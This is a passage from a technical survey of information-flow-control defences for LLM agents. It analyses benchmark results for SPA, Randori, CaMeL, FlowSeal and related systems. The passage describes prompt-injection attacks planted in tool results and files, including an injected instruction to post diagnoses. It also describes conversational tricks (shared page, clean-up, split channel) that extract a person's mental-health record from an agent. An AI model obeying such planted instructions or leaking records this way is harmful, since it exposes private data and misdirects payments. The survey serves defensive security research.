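An endorsement breaks part of LLMbda's main theorem, because untrusted data can then affect results labelled trusted. Garby and colleagues prove a second theorem, insulated noninterference, which shows that endorsement doesn't weaken the secrecy guarantee. The theorem requires each label to have independent secrecy and trust parts, and endorsement to change only the trust part.

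The reason is easiest to see from the observer's position. Write each label as (s, t), where s is the secrecy part and t the trust part. Someone with clearance c can see a value exactly when

s ⊑ c

whatever t is. Suppose a program endorses Ana's leave note, which changes its label from ({health}, untrusted) to ({health}, trusted). The secrecy part stays the same, so readers of #cover could not see the note before the endorsement and cannot see it afterwards. Anything the agent computes from the note still inherits {health}, and so does any branch that tests it. Two runs that differ only in health data therefore continue to look the same to those readers, with the usual exception for runs that don't finish.

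The theorem holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. If the agent has endorsed a file containing the instruction "post everyone's diagnosis in #cover", it may try to do so, but `read_leave` returns data labelled {health}, and the posting tool's label check stops the run. The same file could still make the agent book ten agency workers, because that action needs no secret data.

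The condition fails if the two kinds of restriction share one scale. Suppose a system has only three labels, in the order

public and trusted ⊑ untrusted ⊑ secret

This system can make a secret value trusted only by moving it to the bottom of the scale, which also makes it public. If the system tracked trust and secrecy separately, the value could become trusted and stay secret.

The theorem also holds with the roles reversed, so declassification leaves the trust guarantee intact. But using both in the same agent can still be unsafe. For example, a tool might declassify an answer about someone's leave whenever the request for it is trusted. If the agent endorses a file that contains an attacker's request, that request becomes trusted and the tool releases the answer, even though the endorsement itself didn't change the answer's secrecy label.

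## What the checks cost and stop in benchmark tests

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual benchmark for the systems described so far. It gives an agent simulated tools and a request, such as to read a file and make the payment it describes. After the run, it checks the agent's output and the final state of the simulated environment. Utility is the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task.

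To test security, AgentDojo plants an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns. The attack success rate is the share of these runs in which the attacker's goal comes about. Each attacked run combines one task with one goal:

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
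| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so that score means little without the utility score. Neither score measures leaks that no attacker planned. If an agent posted "This team needs cover" because Ana was on medical leave, AgentDojo would record only a completed task.

### SPA's results

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on all 949 combinations, using gpt-5.4-nano as both planner and quarantined model. They chose a version of the attack in which the attacker knows the sequence of tools the target task requires. They ran SPA with its label check on and off, and with two kinds of planner. One planner saw the installed tools. The other invented the tools it needed, as in ACE, and SPA then matched them to installed ones.

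| Planner | Label check | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees installed tools | off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Sees installed tools | on | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Invents tools | off | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Invents tools | on | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

These averages weight each suite by its number of attacked runs, so the workspace suite accounts for 59% of the total. If every task counts equally, the label check reduced utility from 52.6% to 27.8%, or from 51 completed tasks to 27.

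The check lost those 24 tasks and stopped four of 949 attacks. All four targeted banking task 12. The other 945 failed without any label check, because SPA's planner never reads the tool results that contain the planted instructions.

The attack was a poor test of the label check, which may not be as bad a tradeoff as these results suggest. The attack tries to hijack a planner that reads tool results. An attacker who knew about SPA would more likely plant a false value, such as their own account number in an invoice. The plan would then follow the steps the user intended but pass that number to the payment tool, and only a trust label could stop it. Girrens and Wang use this threat to motivate their design but didn't build a set of attacks around it.

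With the check on, the share of runs that reached execution fell from about 81% to about 37%, and the check refused about 53%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the refusals to trust labels. Emails and web pages are untrusted, but many tools that change something require trusted arguments, and users often want the agent to act on what it has read. They don't report how many refusals came from sensitivity labels.

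The plans that passed the check also seem to have been easier. Dividing utility by the share of runs that reached execution gives a success rate of about 78% with the check on and 65% with it off. The check probably lets through requests that only read and report, which are simpler to complete.

The check's effect also varied by suite. Girrens and Wang describe drops of about 25–35 percentage points in workspace, Slack and travel, and 6 points, or one task, in banking. They call these drops in attack success, but they presumably mean utility, because attack success was never above 0.4% overall.

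SPA did much worse when the planner had to invent its tools, and no travel task succeeded. About 75% of runs with invented tools ended because SPA couldn't match an invented tool to an installed one, so the label check had few plans left to refuse.

### Tasks spread over several requests

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't test what SPA stores for later. Girrens and Wang therefore made AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests. They hand-drew a graph of what each step of a task needs from earlier steps, and a program cut the graph into turns. GPT-5.4 then wrote each turn as a user message, and Girrens and Wang reviewed the messages. Any planted instruction is there from the start and can affect every later turn.

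The label check had a similar effect here, reducing utility from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%. With the check on, AgentDojo recorded successful attacks in two travel runs where SPA had refused the plan. Two out of 949 is 0.2%, so these appear to be the only recorded successes, and the true rate was probably zero.

The planner could usually find stored results again from its notes about them. When a later request depended on a result that SPA had stored, the plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time with the check off and 89.9% with it on. Often the earlier request had failed, so there was nothing to retrieve. Counting those cases as misses lowers the figures to 80.1% and 73.4%.

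Girrens and Wang also tried showing the stored values to the planner, with the label check off. Utility rose from 62.5% to 65.9%, and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%. They note that most of the planted instructions never had a chance to become a later plan, so the small increase in attack success doesn't show that the practice is safe. The practice could do more damage to private data, because they found that the planner may copy a stored value into the new plan as a literal. A return date copied this way would lose its {health} label.

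### Randori and CaMeL on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues ran their agent, Randori, on the 16 banking tasks and 144 attack combinations, three times each. They also reran CaMeL, with and without its policy checks. The ± figures in the table are 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns separate the 97 combinations that a fixed plan should defeat by itself from the 47 in which the plan might contain the calls the attack needs.

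| Agent | Model | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Successful attacks, 97 combinations | Successful attacks, 47 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% ± 18.9 | 65% ± 6.7 | 0 of 291 | 2 of 141 |
| | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% ± 20.0 | 63.4% ± 6.8 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 59.5% ± 6.2 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 60.2% ± 7.2 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
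| | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 56.2% ± 6.8 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 71.1% ± 7.7 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 72.2% ± 7.4 | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 30% ± 8.1 | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 41.5% ± 7.9 | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori, whose label checks are always on, matches CaMeL when CaMeL runs without policies and completes about twice as many tasks when CaMeL runs with them. The results support this, but the intervals are wide because there are only 16 tasks, each run three times. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori's interval is 56% to 94%, which slightly overlaps the 11% to 64% interval for CaMeL with policies. The gap is clearer under attack, where the calculation uses 144 combinations instead of 16 tasks.

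The attacked runs of CaMeL are incomplete. Each agent should have had 432 with each model, but the utility figures for CaMeL without policies come from only 135 runs with GPT-5.2 and 144 with MiMo-v2.5, and those for CaMeL with policies come from 233 and 357. If the missing runs were on unusually hard or easy tasks, the true figures could be quite different.

The two agents also enforce different rules. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner can endorse untrusted data. In tests without attacks, removing endorsement reduced Randori's utility by 12.5 percentage points with Qwen3.7-plus and 10.4 with MiMo-v2.5. Three tasks need endorsement because they ask the agent to act on an untrusted file. Without endorsement, Randori still did better than CaMeL with policies, so endorsement accounts for only part of the difference. Some of the rest may come from the policies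 Randori leaves out.

Garby and colleagues use the split between attacks to show that label checks may contribute little to a high security score. Their results suggest that even the group of 47 hardly tests enforcement, since CaMeL resisted 279 of the 282 attacks in that group with its policies off. Over both groups, five of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 succeeded with them, so the policies did stop some attacks, but almost all attacks failed without them.

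Both successful attacks on Randori occurred in runs of the same test case. The user asked the agent to make a payment based on a text file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the planner had endorsed whatever the file contained. Garby and colleagues say that removing endorsement blocks this attack. They didn't test GPT-5.2, the only model on which the attack succeeded, without endorsement, but the label rules would block the payment whichever model wrote the plan.

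A few cases of this kind recur across systems. According to Garby and colleagues, the original CaMeL evaluation also had a successful attack that used a payment document. Another apparent success there came from an agent quoting hotel reviews word for word, which matched the text AgentDojo looks for. The same false match caused tacit's only recorded failure. A label check can't determine whether an invoice is genuine or change how the benchmark scores a quotation.

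### Results for TypeGuard, tacit, FIDES and ACE

Zhou and colleagues tested TypeGuard on AgentDojo's Slack suite, and Garby and colleagues summarize the results. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks. Odersky and colleagues tested tacit on all four AgentDojo suites with two models, and one attack succeeded in 1,926 trials.

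Neither agent separates a planner that writes the code from a model that reads untrusted data. Garby and colleagues argue that almost every attack therefore tests these systems' type checks, whereas CaMeL's design defeats most banking attacks before any policy applies. The results can't be compared in detail because the suites, models, attacks and numbers of repetitions differ.

FIDES also depends heavily on its checks, since its planner receives tool results unless FIDES hides them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo with suitable policies, and that every planner tested was vulnerable without policy checks.

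The experiments also measured the effect of hiding data separately from the effect of refusing calls. With policy checks off, FIDES's machinery for hiding and inspecting data reduced utility by 6.3% compared with a basic planner. With the checks on, that machinery let FIDES complete 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Both models are old now. A newer planner may handle variables better, but the same label rules would still apply.

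ACE was tested on different benchmarks. Li and colleagues report that it prevented every attack in InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, two collections of prompt injections, and achieved over 80% utility on a set of tool-use tasks from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. With the label check off, SPA's version of planning with invented tools had a utility of only 14.1% on AgentDojo. The planning method is similar, but the tasks, models and matching rules differ, so this result is weak evidence of how ACE would do on AgentDojo.

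### A direct test of private-data leaks

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reveal private records to people who shouldn't have them. The attackers write to the agent and ask for things, rather than planting instructions in tool results. In one scenario, an agent working for Jane Thompson has a record of Mark Evans's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it.

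Most existing defences are prompts that tell the agent when to refuse. One of the strictest, from the earlier SPR benchmark, requires the agent to check who is asking and then wait for a message from the person whose data it is. Attacks that forged that person's consent or invented an emergency obtained at most 3% of the private items from an agent with this prompt.

Shim and colleagues got past it by making requests that didn't look like requests for information:

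- In the shared-page attack, Emily sets up a page for joint notes and asks the agent to fill in Jane's section.
- In the clean-up attack, she lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the ones that don't match its records. The statements left over are true.
- In the split-channel attack, she emails the agent asking it to reply only "completed", while instructions on a separate page tell it to write the details there.

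Their own defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It lets people the owner has approved receive the content and blocks anyone on a blocklist. For anyone else, FlowSeal sends the proposed text and the relevant private records to a separate model, which outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model never receives the conversation, so the attacker can't send it arguments directly.

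They ran 105 scenarios three times each, mainly with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, and had DeepSeek-R1 judge whether private items had leaked. These are the percentages of items that leaked:

| Attack | Strict consent prompt | Range for five existing defences | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged consent | 1.9% | 1.2–19.2% | 0.0% |
| Excuses for skipping consent | 3.0% | 1.7–32.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared page | 52.2% | 31.8–89.9% | 0.5% |
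| Clean-up | 75.6% | 54.2–75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split channel | 43.8% | 13.3–63.9% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal's rates were also low on scenarios adapted from other benchmarks, PrivacyLens (0.5%) and ConVerse (3.3%). Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference. On harmless requests that needed no private data, FlowSeal completed 72.4% of tasks, compared with 44.7% for the strict prompt and 75.9% for the best existing defence.

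An average run with FlowSeal cost $0.109, compared with $0.092 with no defence, and took 37% longer. Much of the extra time was spent on retries after FlowSeal blocked a message.

Shim and colleagues also removed parts of FlowSeal one at a time, which shows how much of this protection comes from the labels:

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked in the shared-page attack | Harmless tasks completed |
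|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without detailed instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checking model always answers "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checking model always answers "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The fourth version, which is close to a purely label-based check, completed no tasks. FlowSeal treats the agent as having received all private records from the start, so the labels alone would forbid every message to an unapproved person, including general advice. The static analysis of an agent loop has the same problem with the canteen menu. FlowSeal is usable only because a model makes exceptions.

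The paper's confidentiality theorem therefore holds unless the checking model wrongly answers "SAFE", so the small leak rates largely measure that model's mistakes. Shim and colleagues say the model sometimes misses paraphrases. In another failure, FlowSeal released a health detail because nobody had registered it as private. Differences of about a percentage point may also be noise, since even the version that blocked every unapproved message had a leak rate of 1.3%.

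The comparison didn't include FIDES, partly because it didn't fit the test software. Shim and colleagues also wrongly say that the language model enforces FIDES's policies, when FIDES does this by comparing labels in ordinary code. It would probably have blocked these attacks once a private record entered the conversation, along with many harmless replies.

### How close the tests come to implicit flows

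The clean-up attack is the closest of these tests to an implicit flow. Suppose a colleague posts "Ana is having an operation" and "Ana is on holiday" on a shared page and asks the agent to delete whichever is false. The colleague wrote both sentences, so neither came from Ana's record. But the colleague learns which is true by seeing which one the agent deletes, just as readers of #cover learn from whether a message appears.

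FlowSeal can catch this if the agent saves a new version of the whole page, because the checking model can compare the remaining sentence with Ana's record. A call such as `delete_entry(2)` would give the model only a number. If the agent deleted nothing because every entry was true, FlowSeal would have no call to intercept.

A smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts came less close to testing an implicit flow, because it counted only private facts that appeared word for word in what the agent wrote. The clean-up attack obtained 34.7% of private items from an agent protected by PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model gives advice that the agent can ignore. FlowSeal reduced this to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrote a block of "verified entries" containing Mark's diagnoses, which a tracker that followed only explicit flows could have caught.

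AgentDojo tests branches even less, since only nine of its tasks are conditional. Girrens and Wang don't report results for those nine separately. If the pc rule had refused all nine and nothing else, utility could have fallen by at most 9 percentage points, so rejected branches can't explain most of SPA's loss. Loops could add to the pc rule's share of the loss, since a loop over an untrusted list makes every step inside it untrusted too, but Girrens and Wang's classification has no category for loops.

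TaintBench, the benchmark for NeuroTaint, includes flows that affect only a decision, but it tests tools that search a log after the run, not tools that check a plan.

To test an agent for implicit flows, a tester would compare pairs of runs in which only the private records differ, as noninterference requires. Because model output varies between runs, the tester would have to run each version many times. Testing loops would require records that change the number of passes, and the tester would have to log halts and refusals as well as messages. Neither the published AgentDojo results for SPA, Randori and CaMeL nor the FlowSeal study includes such a comparison.

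### Separating false alarms from correct refusals

SPA's 53% refusal rate includes plans with a flow that the policy is meant to forbid, such as a payment to an account number from an untrusted email. It may also include safe plans whose labels were higher than necessary, such as a plan that uses only Ana's department from a record labelled {health}. A better analysis could allow the safe plans, but the forbidden ones can run only if someone changes the policy or authorizes an exception.

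The lost utility doesn't distinguish them either. The 24 tasks that SPA lost contained no attacks, so the payments would have gone to the right people. But the check must be made before the run, when the account number could still be anything, so refusing a plan can be correct even if that run would have done no harm.

When Garby and colleagues turned off endorsement, they identified three tasks that need an untrusted file to control an action requiring trust. The policy is meant to refuse such tasks. They report that the TypeGuard team also found that many Slack tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Neither team sorted all its refusals into correct ones and false alarms.

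Shim and colleagues also tested cases in which sharing was the right outcome. They rewrote their attacks as legitimate requests and told the data's owner to agree if asked. FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of these disclosures, compared with 61.0–66.6% for the three SPR prompts and 85.6% for a defence that uses a model to filter outgoing messages.

They attribute this to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often, 0.71 times per run compared with about once for the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because FlowSeal also completed fewer disclosures per request, about 0.46 compared with about 0.65 for the SPR prompts. Some disclosures must have failed after the agent asked for consent, but the published figures don't show whether FlowSeal blocked them or the agent gave up.

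For a clearer measurement, a tester could run each refused plan in a simulated environment with the check off, change the private records, and see whether anything visible to an uncleared person changed. The refusal was correct if something did, and probably a false alarm if nothing changed over a wide range of records. The same method works for trust if the tester changes the untrusted data and looks for different payments or messages.

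Running SPA with sensitivity labels but no trust labels would also help. Trust checks caused most of its refusals, so the 24 lost tasks are a poor estimate of how many a company would lose if it only wanted to keep health data out of #cover.
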